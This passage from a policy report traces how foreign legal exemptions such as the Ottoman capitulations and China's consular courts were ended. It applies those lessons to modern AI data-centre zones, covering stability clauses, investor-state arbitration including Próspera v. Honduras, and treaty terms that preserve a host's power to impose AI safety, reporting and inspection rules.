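Treaties also fixed the empire's customs duties. From the early 1860s the import duty was 8%, and the government could not raise it unless the powers agreed. They accepted 11% in 1907, after years of talks, on condition that most of the extra money went to Macedonia, where they were supervising the finances. Italy accepted 15% in the treaty that ended its war with the empire in 1912, but the other powers did not. The government began to charge 15% only when it abolished the capitulations in October 1914.

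This control helped the system last. It kept the government short of money for judges and police while the powers were telling it to improve its courts. It also gave the powers something to bargain with. Cassano reports that in treaty talks in 1890 the powers obtained new openings for their companies in railways, electricity and telephones.

Direct taxes raised the same difficulty. The British residents of Constantinople wrote in their 1922–23 pamphlet, *The Capitulations*, "We cannot be taxed without the consent of our own authorities." Egypt introduced its first general income tax in 1939, two years after the powers gave up their veto.

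Foreign control over tariffs and courts did not always end at the same time. Japan regained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899 but could not set its own tariffs until 1911. China regained control of its tariffs by 1930, thirteen years before it got rid of the British and American courts.

### Judges and lawyers with something to lose

In September 1873 Egyptian police sealed a beerhouse in Cairo's Azbakeya gardens because its French tenant, Delphine Escoffier, had not paid her rent. The next day the French consul put his own seals on the door. Todd suggests a family connection may have played a part. Escoffier's son-in-law, Jules Rosé, earned his living partly by pleading cases before French consular courts, and the consulate also employed him as a witness for civil records. The French foreign ministry eventually decided Escoffier had no case because the Egyptian tribunal had followed French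 commercial law.

Three years later Egypt opened its Mixed Courts, which took over most civil cases involving foreigners from the consuls. Most of the judges were Westerners, and they applied codes modelled on French law. Some historians have treated the courts as a recovery of Egyptian sovereignty because they acted in the name of Egypt's ruler, but Todd argues that they did more to entrench foreign jurisdiction. The judges' later behaviour supports Todd's view. They resisted the government's attempts to regulate them, even after Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and controlled its government. They also widened their jurisdiction by hearing disputes between Egyptians if a foreigner had a financial interest in the outcome, such as shares in a company involved in the dispute.

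An emergency could enlarge the role of foreigners, as it did at Shanghai's Mixed Court, where a Chinese magistrate sat with a foreign assessor. When revolution broke out in 1911, the foreign consuls took over the court, saying that someone had to keep it running. They chose and paid the magistrates, and assessors began to sit in civil cases between Chinese people. No treaty gave the consuls these powers, but they kept them until 1927.

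In *Legal Imperialism*, Kayaoglu counts 26 British, 18 American and 18 French courts in China in about 1926. Their judges, clerks and lawyers knew exactly what they would lose if the system ended. The Chinese litigants who might have gained were scattered and had no vote in London, Washington or Paris.

### The demand for reform first

In 1902 Britain promised to help China reform its courts, and to give up British jurisdiction once it was "satisfied that the state of the Chinese laws" and their administration justified doing so. Article XII of *The British Commercial Treaty with China* added "other considerations" to the test without explaining them. The United States and Japan made similar promises the following year. China could not tell from these clauses which reforms would be enough, and each foreign government would judge for itself.

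The best way for Chinese judges to prove that they treated foreigners fairly was to try them, but the treaties mostly prevented this. Turkey faced the same obstacle at the Lausanne peace conference of 1922–23. Camillo Garroni, the Italian chairman of the commission on foreigners, objected that Turkish justice had "not yet been able to give proof of its worth". China at least had some evidence by the 1920s, because Germans and Russians there had lost their consular courts and came before Chinese judges.

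The powers agreed in 1921 to send a commission to examine China's legal system, but it did not meet until 1926. It had members from thirteen countries, including China, and the other twelve all held the privileges under examination. Its report of 16 September 1926 recommended further reforms before those countries gave up their privileges. The recommendation was more than a pretext, because rival armies controlled much of China and their commanders interfered with judges.

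The 1926 report remained in use after conditions in China had changed. The United States cited it in August 1929 when refusing a Chinese request to end extraterritoriality, although by then the Nationalists had set up a new national government and were issuing new legal codes. China replied that judging it by the report was "doing no justice" to its government's policy. *Directory and Chronicle 1936* (1936) reprints both the American note and the Chinese reply.

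### What the British residents feared

The British residents of Constantinople admitted in their pamphlet that "we do occupy a favoured position". They were willing to pay the same taxes as Turks if officials applied them fairly. But they refused to surrender "a single point affecting the inviolability of person or domicile", and expected to leave if they came under Turkish courts.

The residents had reasons to be afraid. They remembered senior officials who had extorted money and banished people without trial, and the new Nationalist government had already seized a British-owned railway. British subjects had lost more than £15 million in Turkey during the First World War, by the pamphlet's estimate. The residents also warned people in Britain that losing this trade would add to unemployment there.

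Their commercial evidence was weaker. They wrote that by 1914 one British business was left in Aleppo and none in Damascus, and they took this as proof that merchants could survive only near a strong consulate or embassy. But British trade inland had declined while the capitulations were in force, so the privileges had not been enough to save it.

The pamphlet reprints a joint memorandum by the British, French and Italian chambers of commerce, dated 4 October 1922. If the Allies had to declare the capitulations abolished "to satisfy the pride of the Turkish nation", the chambers wanted the same rights re-established "under another form" and even strengthened. Allied negotiators sought something similar at Lausanne a few months later, when they asked for foreign judges in Turkish courts.

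### Five exits

| Host | How long it lasted | How it ended | What the host gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 41 years, 1858–1899 | Treaties signed from 1894 | Opened the whole country to foreigners; kept their perpetual leases; accepted tariff limits until 1911 |
| Ottoman Empire | At least 441 years from the first Venetian grant (dated to 1454 or 1482), 354 from the French one of 1569 | Repudiated in 1914, restored after defeat, abolished at Lausanne in 1923 | Foreign legal advisers for at least five years; tariff limits until 1929 |
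| Siam | About 82 years, 1855–1937 | In stages, from 1883 | Territory; a long period of foreign supervision of its courts |
| Egypt | 420 years, 1517–1937 | Conference at Montreux | Kept the Mixed Courts for another twelve years |
| China | 100 years, 1843–1943 | Wartime treaties with Britain and the United States | Recognised foreigners' existing property rights |

Japan first disputed what the exemption covered. Howland (2018) explains in *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia* that the Japanese government insisted foreigners had to obey Japanese law and were exempt only from Japanese courts. Foreign diplomats often disagreed. During a cholera epidemic in July 1879, Japan ordered a German ship, the *Hesperia*, into quarantine. The German minister had a German doctor inspect it, and a warship then escorted it to Yokohama before the quarantine ended. Cholera killed about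 100,000 people in Japan that year, though the epidemic had started before the ship arrived. Japan's legal position was sensible, but a safety rule was of little use against a foreign ship when Japan could not enforce it.

In the 1880s Japan considered putting foreign judges in its courts, but dropped the idea after a public outcry. Britain agreed to a treaty with better terms for Japan on 16 July 1894. UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan* shows that it came into force on 17 July 1899, which gave Japan five years to finish introducing its new legal codes.

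One privilege, foreigners' perpetual leases in Japan's old settlements, lasted until 1942, more than forty years after the foreign courts ended. The *Treaty between Great Britain and Japan* confirmed these leases and barred Japan from adding new conditions to them. Japan tried to tax the buildings on this land, but an arbitration tribunal ruled against it in 1905.

In the summer of 1914, the Ottoman government offered Britain and France its neutrality in return for abolishing the capitulations. The two countries gave no adequate guarantee, so on 9 September it told the embassies that the capitulations would end on 1 October. It then closed the foreign post offices, taxed foreigners and shut the consular courts. Even Germany and Austria-Hungary, which wanted the empire on their side in the war, protested at first. Germany accepted the abolition in January 1917.

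Defeat in 1918 reversed these gains. The Treaty of Sèvres of 1920 would have restored the capitulations and extended them to Allied countries, such as Japan, that had not held them before the war. But Mustafa Kemal's Nationalists rejected the treaty and defeated Greece in 1922, which forced the Allies to negotiate again. At Lausanne the Turkish delegate, İsmet Pasha, walked out in February 1923 rather than accept foreign judges. In the final settlement Turkey accepted foreign legal advisers who could not decide cases. It also signed a seven-year agreement on foreigners' rights and a five-year agreement on the courts.

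Siam regained jurisdiction over foreigners in stages, partly by ceding territory. In 1883 Britain let a Siamese court in Chiang Mai try British subjects, though the consul could take over a case. Siam ceded provinces in what is now Cambodia to France in 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In exchange, Siamese courts gained more power over French and British subjects, many of whom were Asians from the colonies. The United States gave up its consular courts in 1920 without asking for land, but kept the right to remove cases from most Siamese courts until five years after Siam had completed its legal codes. Siam finished the codes in 1935, and new treaties in 1937 and 1938 ended the remaining exemptions.

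Egypt needed British support to end the capitulations. Britain promised that support in an alliance treaty in 1936, and the powers abolished the capitulations at Montreux the next year. The Mixed Courts took over the criminal cases that consuls had heard and continued until October 1949.

China announced that foreigners would come under its laws from 1 January 1930, but did not enforce the order. Britain was close to agreeing a treaty in 1931 when Japan invaded Manchuria and the talks lapsed. By the time Britain and the United States signed treaties on 11 January 1943 to give up their courts in China, those courts had already stopped working because Japan occupied Shanghai and most of the other treaty ports.

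### Did legal reform bring the system down?

The political scientist Turan Kayaoglu (2007) thinks legal reform best explains how the exemptions ended. *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* compares Japan with China and concludes that Western states gave up their courts once the host had built a state-run legal system. Japan fits this well, having adopted a constitution and European-style codes before it recovered its jurisdiction. China reformed more slowly and waited much longer. Siam's last treaties also came soon after it completed its codes.

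The Ottoman dates are harder to explain this way. The empire issued commercial and criminal codes based on French models in the 1850s, but the powers still refused to give up their exemptions in 1871 and 1881. They gave them up in 1923, before Turkey closed its religious courts in 1924 and adopted a Swiss-inspired civil code in 1926. *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire* gives some weight to Turkish military strength but judges that past reforms and promises of more were the deciding factor. That may explain why Western governments could defend the decision at home, but not why they demanded foreign judges in 1922 and dropped the demand in 1923, when Turkish courts had hardly changed.

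Egypt is another poor fit, because its national courts had applied French-style codes since 1883 and foreigners remained exempt for another 54 years. China's reforms, mostly from around 1930, help to explain why Britain was ready to negotiate then, but not why it signed in 1943, when much of China was under occupation.

Looking only at the countries that negotiated their way out also leaves out most of the places where Britain held extraterritorial rights. Kayaoglu lists sixteen, and in eleven of them the rights ended because a foreign state occupied the country or made it a protectorate. Korea, for example, had begun to reform its courts in the 1890s, but Japan annexed it in 1910. The five that negotiated were Japan, Turkey, Iran, Siam and China. By Kayaoglu's dates, British rights lasted a median of 27 years in the eleven places that lost their independence and 98 years in the five that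 negotiated.

These figures are rough. For former Levant Company territories, Kayaoglu counts from 1825, when the British government took over the company's courts, and the Egyptian entry stops at the British protectorate of 1914, although the capitulations continued until 1937. But the figures suggest that foreign courts could end quickly when a country lost its independence. The five negotiated cases include only reforming states that survived, so they may make reform look more effective than it was.

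### War and rivalry

Todd takes almost the opposite view from Kayaoglu, writing that diplomacy and war, rather than legal reform, brought about abolition in Turkey and China. Oddly, Todd's footnote for this claim cites Kayaoglu's book. Turkey is the best evidence for Todd's claim. The Allies refused to accept abolition in 1920, when the Ottoman Empire had been defeated, but accepted it in 1923, after the Nationalists had won a war and the Allies had little desire to fight another.

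Military strength does not explain Japan's treaty with Britain nearly as well. Japan's victory over China impressed Europe, but Britain had signed the treaty nine days before the war's first naval battle. Siam never defeated a European power. British troops were still in Egypt in 1937, and China was fighting for survival in 1943.

Kayaoglu raises a broader objection to explanations based on power. Western states did not impose extraterritoriality in Latin America, even where governments were weak, while minor powers such as Belgium held it in the Ottoman Empire. In 1905 a Belgian named Charles Edouard Joris helped plant a bomb that missed the sultan and killed 26 people. An Ottoman court sentenced him to death, but Belgium claimed sole jurisdiction, and the Ottoman government eventually released him. Belgium could not have forced this outcome alone. This is good evidence that a shared idea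 of Western legal superiority supported the system. That idea explains less about how the exemptions ended, since the same governments could hold it for decades and then abandon their courts abroad when they needed something else.

Competition between the powers could also have freed hosts from the exemptions, if one power had given up its own to win a host's favour and the others had followed. Before 1914 this mostly failed. Germany told the Ottomans in 1890 that it would give up the capitulations only if every other power did the same, so it risked nothing by offering. Kayaoglu finds that the powers consulted each other and kept a united front at conferences in Tokyo in 1882, Washington in 1921 and Lausanne.

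Rivalry between the powers helped end the exemptions when it turned into war and a power needed the host's help. Germany accepted the Ottoman abolition in 1917, when the two were allies. Britain and the United States signed agreements giving up their exemptions in China in 1943, when they needed to keep China fighting. Two days earlier, Japan had signed a similar agreement with the puppet government it had set up in Nanjing. Egypt partly fits this pattern, because Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1935–36 made Britain keener to settle its differences with Cairo. But rivalry cannot explain the American decision on Siam in 1920, because no competing offer was pressing Washington to act.

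Reform probably weakened the foreigners' stated reason for keeping their courts, and in Japan and Siam it also gave them a timetable for giving those courts up. In Turkey and China, the timing probably depended more on bargaining power, which grew when the foreign powers needed peace or an ally. None of these explanations alone accounts for all five countries.

### Why some exits took longer than others

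The difficulty of leaving the system is better measured from the first serious official effort to change it than from the system's beginning, because the early sultans did not want to leave. Japan raised treaty revision in Washington in 1872 and was free of foreign courts 27 years later. China waited 41 years after the British promise of 1902, and the Ottoman Empire waited 67 years after its request in Paris. In 1867, Egypt proposed reforming foreign jurisdiction, 70 years before Montreux. These starting dates are partly a matter of choice, but they put the wait at between one and three generations.

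Exemptions were easier to end when few of the foreign power's people would lose by it. Hawaii gave up its consular jurisdiction in Japan in January 1893, according to a list of treaties published by Japan's Department of Foreign Affairs. Britain, which had far more residents and trade to protect, signed a treaty giving up its own more than a year later. Japan ended Portugal's jurisdiction in 1892, after Portugal withdrew its consul general to save money and left nobody to run the court. Even a small power's exemption could matter, though, because other powers might claim the same privileges under the most-favoured-nation clause.

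The host state's ability to act alone also mattered. The Ottoman government enforced its repudiation for four years because its opponents were at war and could not stop it. Iran gave notice in 1927, had new laws ready when the privileges ended a year later, and got the foreign powers to accept the change. China's order of 1930 had little effect because its government was not prepared to enforce it against Britain, the United States and Japan together.

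Exemptions ended sooner, and more reliably, when their end depended on a clear test than when a foreign power promised to give them up once it was satisfied. The American treaty with Siam tied the end of the last privileges to the publication of legal codes, an event both sides could observe and date. Britain's promise to China depended on British satisfaction, and the foreign commission could keep asking China for further reforms.

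An expiry date did not always end an exemption. The Mixed Courts in Egypt began in 1876 with a trial period of five years, but the governments kept renewing it, and the courts were still there 61 years later. Egypt could have refused to renew, but the cases would then have gone back to the consuls, which was worse. The Montreux agreement set a final date and provided for Egyptian courts to take over, and the Mixed Courts closed on schedule.

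## What would make a modern AI zone hard to revoke

A modern government can usually repeal the law that created a zone within months, but it may owe the investors money for decades. The French capitulation of 1740 bound later sultans through a single document, whereas a modern zone can rest on a contract, a lease and a treaty at once, and cancelling one leaves the others in force.

### The clauses that bind later governments

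A stability clause is a host state's promise that later changes in its law will not apply to an investor, or that it will compensate the investor for them. Older clauses were meant to freeze the law. Libya's oil concessions of the 1950s provided that the company's contractual rights "shall not be altered except by the mutual consent of the parties". Newer clauses often let the law change but require the host to compensate the investor. In 2000 Turkey promised the companies behind the oil pipeline from Baku to Ceyhan that it would "restore the Economic Equilibrium" if a change in Turkish law hurt their returns.

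A long lease gives the tenant land but not necessarily any exemption from the law. Britain's 1898 convention leased it the land next to Hong Kong for 99 years. A company with a lease of that length must still obey new statutes, but the host may have to buy it out to get the land back early. Australia's Northern Territory leased the port of Darwin to a Chinese-owned company for 99 years in 2015, for A$506 million. Ten years later the federal government was promising to return the port to Australian hands.

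Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor sue a state before a private tribunal under a treaty, law or contract. Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. *Investor's Quest for Judicial Security* compares this system with the consular courts, mixed commissions and arbitration that foreigners used in the Ottoman Empire. Unlike a consul, who judged the merchants, an investment tribunal judges the host government. It usually awards money and cannot strike down a statute.

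A survival clause continues a treaty's protections after the treaty ends. Under the American model investment treaty of 2012, "all other Articles shall continue to apply" to existing investments for ten years after termination. The Energy Charter Treaty protects them for twenty years. Italy left that treaty in 2016, and Rockhopper, a British oil company, sued Italy the following year over a refused drilling concession. The tribunal awarded Rockhopper €190 million in 2022. A review committee annulled the award in 2025, but for reasons unrelated to Italy's withdrawal.

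The exact wording of a survival clause can decide a case. When a new agreement replaced the North American free trade treaty in 2020, it let investors bring claims over older investments for three more years. Particle.news' *ICSID Tribunal Tosses $2.7 Billion Access Business Claim Against Mexico* reports that a tribunal rejected a claim in November 2025 because Mexico had acted after the old treaty ended. The extension preserved the procedure for bringing claims, but not the old treaty's obligations.

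Suppose a host with an AI zone passes a law that makes operators report large training runs and admit inspectors. The effect would depend on which of these terms it had signed:

| Term | Duty to report training runs | Duty to admit inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Clause freezing all law | Does not bind the investor without its consent | Does not bind the investor without its consent |
| Clause compensating for changes | Applies; the host owes very little | Applies; the host pays if inspections stop the machines |
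| Long lease alone | Applies | Applies, if a statute gives inspectors the power to enter |
| Treaty with arbitration | Applies; a claim would probably be too small to bring | Applies; the investor may seek damages for lost business |
| Survival clause | Keeps treaty claims possible for another 10 to 20 years | Same |

In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so an inspection that halted the whole site for two days would cost about $13 million in revenue. Most inspections would not require a halt.

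The United States has no investment treaty offering this kind of arbitration with the Philippines, Israel, the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. An American company in a zone there would need an arbitration clause in its contract, or a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty with the host, as the Netherlands does with the Philippines. At New Clark City, the American government would be the main tenant, so a dispute over the lease could also become a dispute between two states.

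### Exceptions for safety and public order

Many treaties contain exceptions that a host could use to defend an AI law. The investment agreement among South-East Asian countries permits measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order", as well as measures necessary to protect human life or health. The WTO's services agreement has a similar exception, but a footnote limits the public order exception to cases of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. That wording would suit an order to shut down a system that had started attacking hospitals. It fits a routine reporting duty less well, because the purpose of the reports is to find out whether there is a threat.

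Under CAFTA-DR, the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, a non-discriminatory rule that protects "legitimate public welfare objectives", such as safety, counts as indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. But an investor can still bring a separate claim that the same rule was unfair treatment.

An exception may also let the host keep a rule but still leave it owing compensation to investors. Colombia banned mining in its high moorlands, and a Canadian company, Eco Oro, sued. In 2021 most of the tribunal held that the environmental exception in Canada's trade agreement with Colombia let Colombia keep the ban but did not rule out compensation. Eco Oro received nothing because it failed to prove its loss. A host that wants to pass safety laws without compensating investors should therefore state in the text both that it may pass them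 and that it will owe no compensation.

### Próspera v. Honduras

The closest modern test of these promises concerns a Honduran resort island in the Caribbean. Honduras created its first semi-autonomous zones in 2011, and its Supreme Court struck them down in October 2012. Two months later, Congress removed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. In 2013 Congress passed a new law on zones called ZEDEs, from the Spanish for "employment and economic development zones", and the chamber, with its new judges, upheld the law in 2014.

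According to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), the American businessman Erick Brimen and his partners set up Honduras Próspera in Delaware in August 2017. On 29 December the company applied for a zone on the island of Roatán, and the zones' supervisory committee certified it the same day. National law still governed matters including defence, foreign relations, elections and the administration of justice, but the charter provided for the zone to have its own police, prosecutors and prisons, and for a private arbitration centre to hear disputes.

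Honduras had promised investors stability in three different texts:

- Under Article 45 of the 2013 law, if Congress repealed the law, investors would keep their rights for the period in their contracts, which could "not be less than ten (10) years".
- Próspera's contract of March 2021 promised "General Stabilization of Law and Policy" until 15 January 2064 or ten years after a repeal, whichever came first.
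- A treaty with Kuwait, signed on 15 January 2014, guaranteed rights in the zones "for a timeframe of not less than fifty (50) years".

Honduras Próspera is not Kuwaiti, but it argues in its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) that most-favoured-nation clauses in the 2013 law and in CAFTA-DR give it the Kuwaiti terms. Honduras repealed the law in April 2022, so the protection in Próspera's own contract would run out in April 2032. If the Kuwaiti guarantee runs from the day the treaty was signed, it would last until January 2064, almost 32 years longer.

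Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the zone law with immediate effect. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that required a second vote in the next session, which Congress never held. Próspera filed its claim in December, without first going to a Honduran court. It originally asked for about $10.8 billion, which Impakter's *Honduras Withdraws from ICSID Amid Investment Dispute* put at roughly a third of the country's annual output.

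Honduras then withdrew from the ICSID arbitration system, giving notice in February 2024 and ceasing to be a member that August. The case continued because Article 72 of the ICSID Convention keeps a state bound by any consent to arbitration it gave before its notice. Leaving also did not close every route for new claims, since CAFTA-DR lets investors use the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, a United Nations body, instead.

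On 20 September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the whole zone system had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera says that Castro's government had packed the court, and includes the ruling among the acts it is suing over. Its complaint is weakened by the fact that Congress had removed most of the constitutional chamber before the 2014 ruling on which the company relies.

The tribunal has not yet decided whether Honduras broke its promises. In February 2025 it rejected the argument that Próspera should have gone to the Honduran courts first. It accepted that a 1988 Honduran decree had validly set this condition, but held that Honduras had waived it by agreeing to CAFTA-DR's rule that investors must give up local proceedings over the same measures before they start an arbitration.

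Honduras next asked the tribunal to decide six other objections before hearing the rest of the case. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused on 19 March 2026. One objection invoked the treaty's exception for essential security interests. The tribunal provisionally concluded that this objection belonged with the merits, and noted that it might not dispose of the claims under Próspera's contract. So a host that relies on a treaty's exceptions could still lose under a contract that lacks them.

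Another objection was that Próspera had not followed Honduran law in setting up its zone. This may be the most important legal question in the case. A state cannot normally use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty, but tribunals often refuse to protect investments that were illegal when the investor made them. If a later court ruling could make an investment illegal from the start, any host state could cancel its promises that way, but if it could not, a government could bind its successors by signing a contract that its constitution did not allow.

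Since October 2025 the company has asked the tribunal to restore its rights or award it $1.63 billion, about 15% of its original claim, plus $1 million for moral damages. Its experts estimate that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal and is now worth $63.7 million. The $1.69 billion estimate rests mainly on profits the company expected to make. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gave the claim as $10.8 billion in April, although Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) had reported the reduced claim a few days earlier.

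A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID Convention again on 6 March 2026, and Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026) reported that it took effect on 16 August. The country had been outside the system for less than two years. In October, Honduras won a different case when a tribunal declined jurisdiction over a Mexican company's $460 million claim (Sarmiento, 2026, *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en disputa internacional*).

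According to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026), the zones still have no valid basis in Honduran law. Yet Próspera keeps operating. In July it announced a partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA (La Prensa, *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación*, 2026). In September it appointed its own civil prosecutor. Honduras's attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, said the appointment did not comply with Honduran law, and he was preparing action (Lopez, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, 2026). After his office filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, Próspera proposed talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The following month, Tercera Información, an activist outlet, described a renewed push for such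 zones and protests against it (*Honduras*, 2026).

### Do claims deter new rules?

Critics of investment arbitration argue that governments drop or weaken good rules because they fear being sued, an effect known as regulatory chill. The effect is hard to measure because a rule that officials abandon early may leave no public record.

In some well-documented cases, governments loosened or delayed rules after a legal challenge or the threat of one. Indonesia banned open-pit mining in protected forests in 1999, then let 13 companies resume work in 2004 after several had threatened arbitration. In 2009 the Swedish power company Vattenfall sued Germany for about €1.4 billion over conditions that protected the river Elbe from a coal plant in Hamburg. The two sides settled, and the city issued a permit with looser conditions. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would require plain packaging for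 cigarettes but would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Its own law took effect in 2018.

These cases don't show the effect of fear of arbitration alone. Indonesia also wanted mining revenue, and New Zealand was watching a WTO dispute as well as Philip Morris's claim. In a 2020 study of anti-smoking laws across countries, the political scientist Carolina Moehlecke found that governments were slower to adopt the kinds of rule under challenge while the claims were pending. This suggests that a claim can delay rules even in countries that nobody has sued.

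There is also evidence against a general chill. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics found no clear sign of one in health, safety and environmental regulation. Australia kept its packaging law and defeated Philip Morris, and more than twenty countries have since adopted similar rules. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, states have won more than a third of concluded treaty cases and investors just over a quarter. About a fifth were settled, and some settlements, like Hamburg's, may have weakened a rule.

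A government that will probably win may still decide that a rule is not worth the risk. If it thinks only about money, it will drop a rule when:

$$B < pD + L$$

Here $B$ is the rule's expected benefit, $p$ the government's chance of losing a case, $D$ the damages and $L$ the legal costs the government cannot recover. Suppose a power to shut down unsafe data centres would prevent $40 million of expected harm. The government has a 5% chance of losing a $1 billion case and would have $10 million in unrecoverable legal costs. The right-hand side is $60 million, so the government drops the rule even though it has a 95% chance of winning.

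If fear of legal claims discouraged governments from regulating AI, it would probably affect powers to stop machines more than reporting duties, which cost companies little. A company could still challenge a reporting duty as part of a larger case.

Legal costs alone can matter to a poor country. Even though it won, Australia spent nearly A$24 million defending its tobacco packaging law against Philip Morris and recovered only about half.

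Honduras provides evidence for both sides of this argument. It repealed its zone law in 2022 despite the prospect of a claim, and Castro's government did not reverse the repeal when faced with a demand for a third of the country's output. But Próspera itself says the authorities stopped short of forcing it to close. They may have feared a larger award, or they may simply have been reluctant to evict residents and businesses during a lawsuit. If fear of a larger award was the reason, it limited enforcement of the repeal but did not prevent the repeal itself.

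### Would the money come anyway?

Investors reply that a host country cannot have both cheap long-term capital and complete freedom to change its policies. Próspera says that promises of legal stability were central to its decision to invest. When Honduras rejoined the arbitration system, the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, said, "Investment follows trust" (ICSID, 2026). IISD reports that civil society, Indigenous and human rights groups object that the system puts foreign capital ahead of collective rights.

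The cost of political risk is easy to illustrate. An investor that wants an average return of 10% a year, and sees a 2% chance each year of losing everything, needs a higher return in the years when nothing goes wrong:

$$\frac{1.10}{0.98} - 1 \approx 12.2\%$$

On a $10 billion site, the extra 2.2 percentage points come to more than $220 million in the first year. A host that could credibly remove the risk might therefore get a much better deal on tax or rent.

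It is less clear that investment treaties remove much of the risk. In 2021, Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki pooled 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and found that the treaties had close to no effect on foreign investment. Brazil attracts a great deal of foreign investment without giving investors treaty rights to sue it. This evidence covers investment of all kinds, so the effect could be larger for data centres, which companies cannot move once built. It also does not measure the effect of stability promises in individual contracts, which may reassure lenders more than a general treaty does.

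Even where the risk is real, a host does not have to address it by promising not to change its AI safety laws. The World Bank Group and the US government's development finance agency sell companies insurance against expropriation. An insurer that pays a claim may try to recover the money from the host, but an insurance policy does not need to freeze the host's AI laws.

### A lease from 1927

Nobody negotiating a zone today can know which AI laws the host will need in 2060, let alone when a 99-year lease would end in the 2120s. A 99-year lease ending in 2026 would have begun in 1927, before anyone had built an electronic computer. AI chips last about five years, and AI rules have so far changed even faster. The American order to report large computing clusters lasted less than fifteen months, and the EU amended its AI Act two years after passing it.

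Short promises can also bind a host for a long time if it keeps renewing them. Suppose a host gives a company ten years of legal stability in 2027, and the company asks for a new ten-year promise each time it replaces its chips. In 2032 the host extends the protection to 2042, and in 2037 to 2047. A government that wanted to regulate would always have to wait between five and ten years, although no single promise lasted longer than ten. The host could avoid this by limiting each new promise to taxes on the new equipment.

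Treaty protection adds to the wait. Under the American model treaty, a state must give a year's notice to terminate, and a survival clause then protects existing investments for another ten years. A host that gave notice in 2030 could face claims over new measures until 2041. The host could shorten this period if the investor's home state agreed to cancel the survival clause along with the treaty, as most EU members did in 2020 for the treaties among themselves.

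### Who would defend the exemption at home?

Data centres employ few people once they are running. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and that it would have about 100 full-time jobs when complete. Automated factories like those planned at New Clark City would probably employ more. If a zone had only a few hundred workers, few voters would depend on it for their jobs.

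Local governments and power companies have more at stake, so both would resist a law that could close a data centre. A power company that builds a plant for one campus needs that customer for decades, or other households and businesses might have to cover the cost. Data centres supply more than a third of the main budget revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. But that dependence did not stop the county from tightening its rules in 2025, when it ended the automatic approval of data centres in many areas.

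A host might also come to rely on the zone's computers. If its hospitals, banks and ministries ran on them, shutting down the site would interrupt their work, so officials would hesitate to order it. These customers would want the site to stay open, but not necessarily to be exempt from safety law. A hospital, for example, has good reason to want the system it depends on inspected. The host could make a shutdown easier to order by keeping backup capacity outside the zone.

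The people whose jobs an exemption creates are the most likely to defend the exemption itself, as the judges of Egypt's Mixed Courts did. Próspera's private arbitration centre, one of the three claimants against Honduras, is asking only for the return of its right to hear the zone's disputes and seeks no money for itself. An AI zone would create similar jobs if it had its own regulator, licensing office and court instead of using the host country's ordinary agencies.

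### Terms that keep an exit open

Some existing arrangements already contain terms that would help a later government, though none has a full set:

| Term | Existing examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed term or notice | Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg: 24 months' notice. Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft: the host can withdraw approval. New Clark City: both governments must agree to renew the lease |
| Review date | None publicly known; the World Economic Forum proposes a joint commission to review audits |
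| Carve-out for safety law | None for AI rules in general; the Saudi draft allows action against harmful content in virtual hubs |
| Inspection rights | The Saudi draft: a new authority would monitor hubs. Estonia's treaty does the opposite and bars entry without consent |
| Published text | Estonia's treaty, Bahrain's law, the Saudi draft and the April agreement on New Clark City, but not the later Philippine draft |

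A fixed term works best when the agreement also settles what happens when the term ends. BusinessWorld's *PHL, US to break ground Clark AI hub in two years* reports that the land at New Clark City would return to the Philippine government when the lease expired or ended early. The agreement should also return legal authority to the host, whose ordinary law would apply from that date. It could also make the exemptions expire sooner than the lease. A company might keep its land for 50 years but have to justify any exemption every five.

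Review dates help only if the exemption lapses when the two sides fail to agree. Otherwise the investor can keep the exemption by refusing to negotiate.

Colombia's former law on stability contracts, passed in 2005, shows how a host can limit a freeze. Each contract listed the laws it froze, lasted between 3 and 20 years, and generally cost the investor 1% of the investment. The law did not allow contracts to freeze rules on certain subjects, including the soundness of banks. A host could exclude AI safety rules in the same way. At Colombia's rate, the investor in a $10 billion site would pay $100 million, which would discourage it from asking for more stability than it needed.

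The Baku–Ceyhan pipeline offers a precedent for a safety carve-out. After criticism from Amnesty International, the pipeline company signed an undertaking in 2003 not to use its stability terms against new rules on human rights, health, safety or the environment, provided they were no stricter than recognised international standards. That limit would work poorly for AI, where there are few settled standards to compare a new law with. A zone agreement could instead provide:

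> Nothing in this agreement, the lease or any related contract prevents the host from applying non-discriminatory laws on AI safety, reporting or inspection, whenever adopted. The host owes no compensation for the effects of applying them in good faith.

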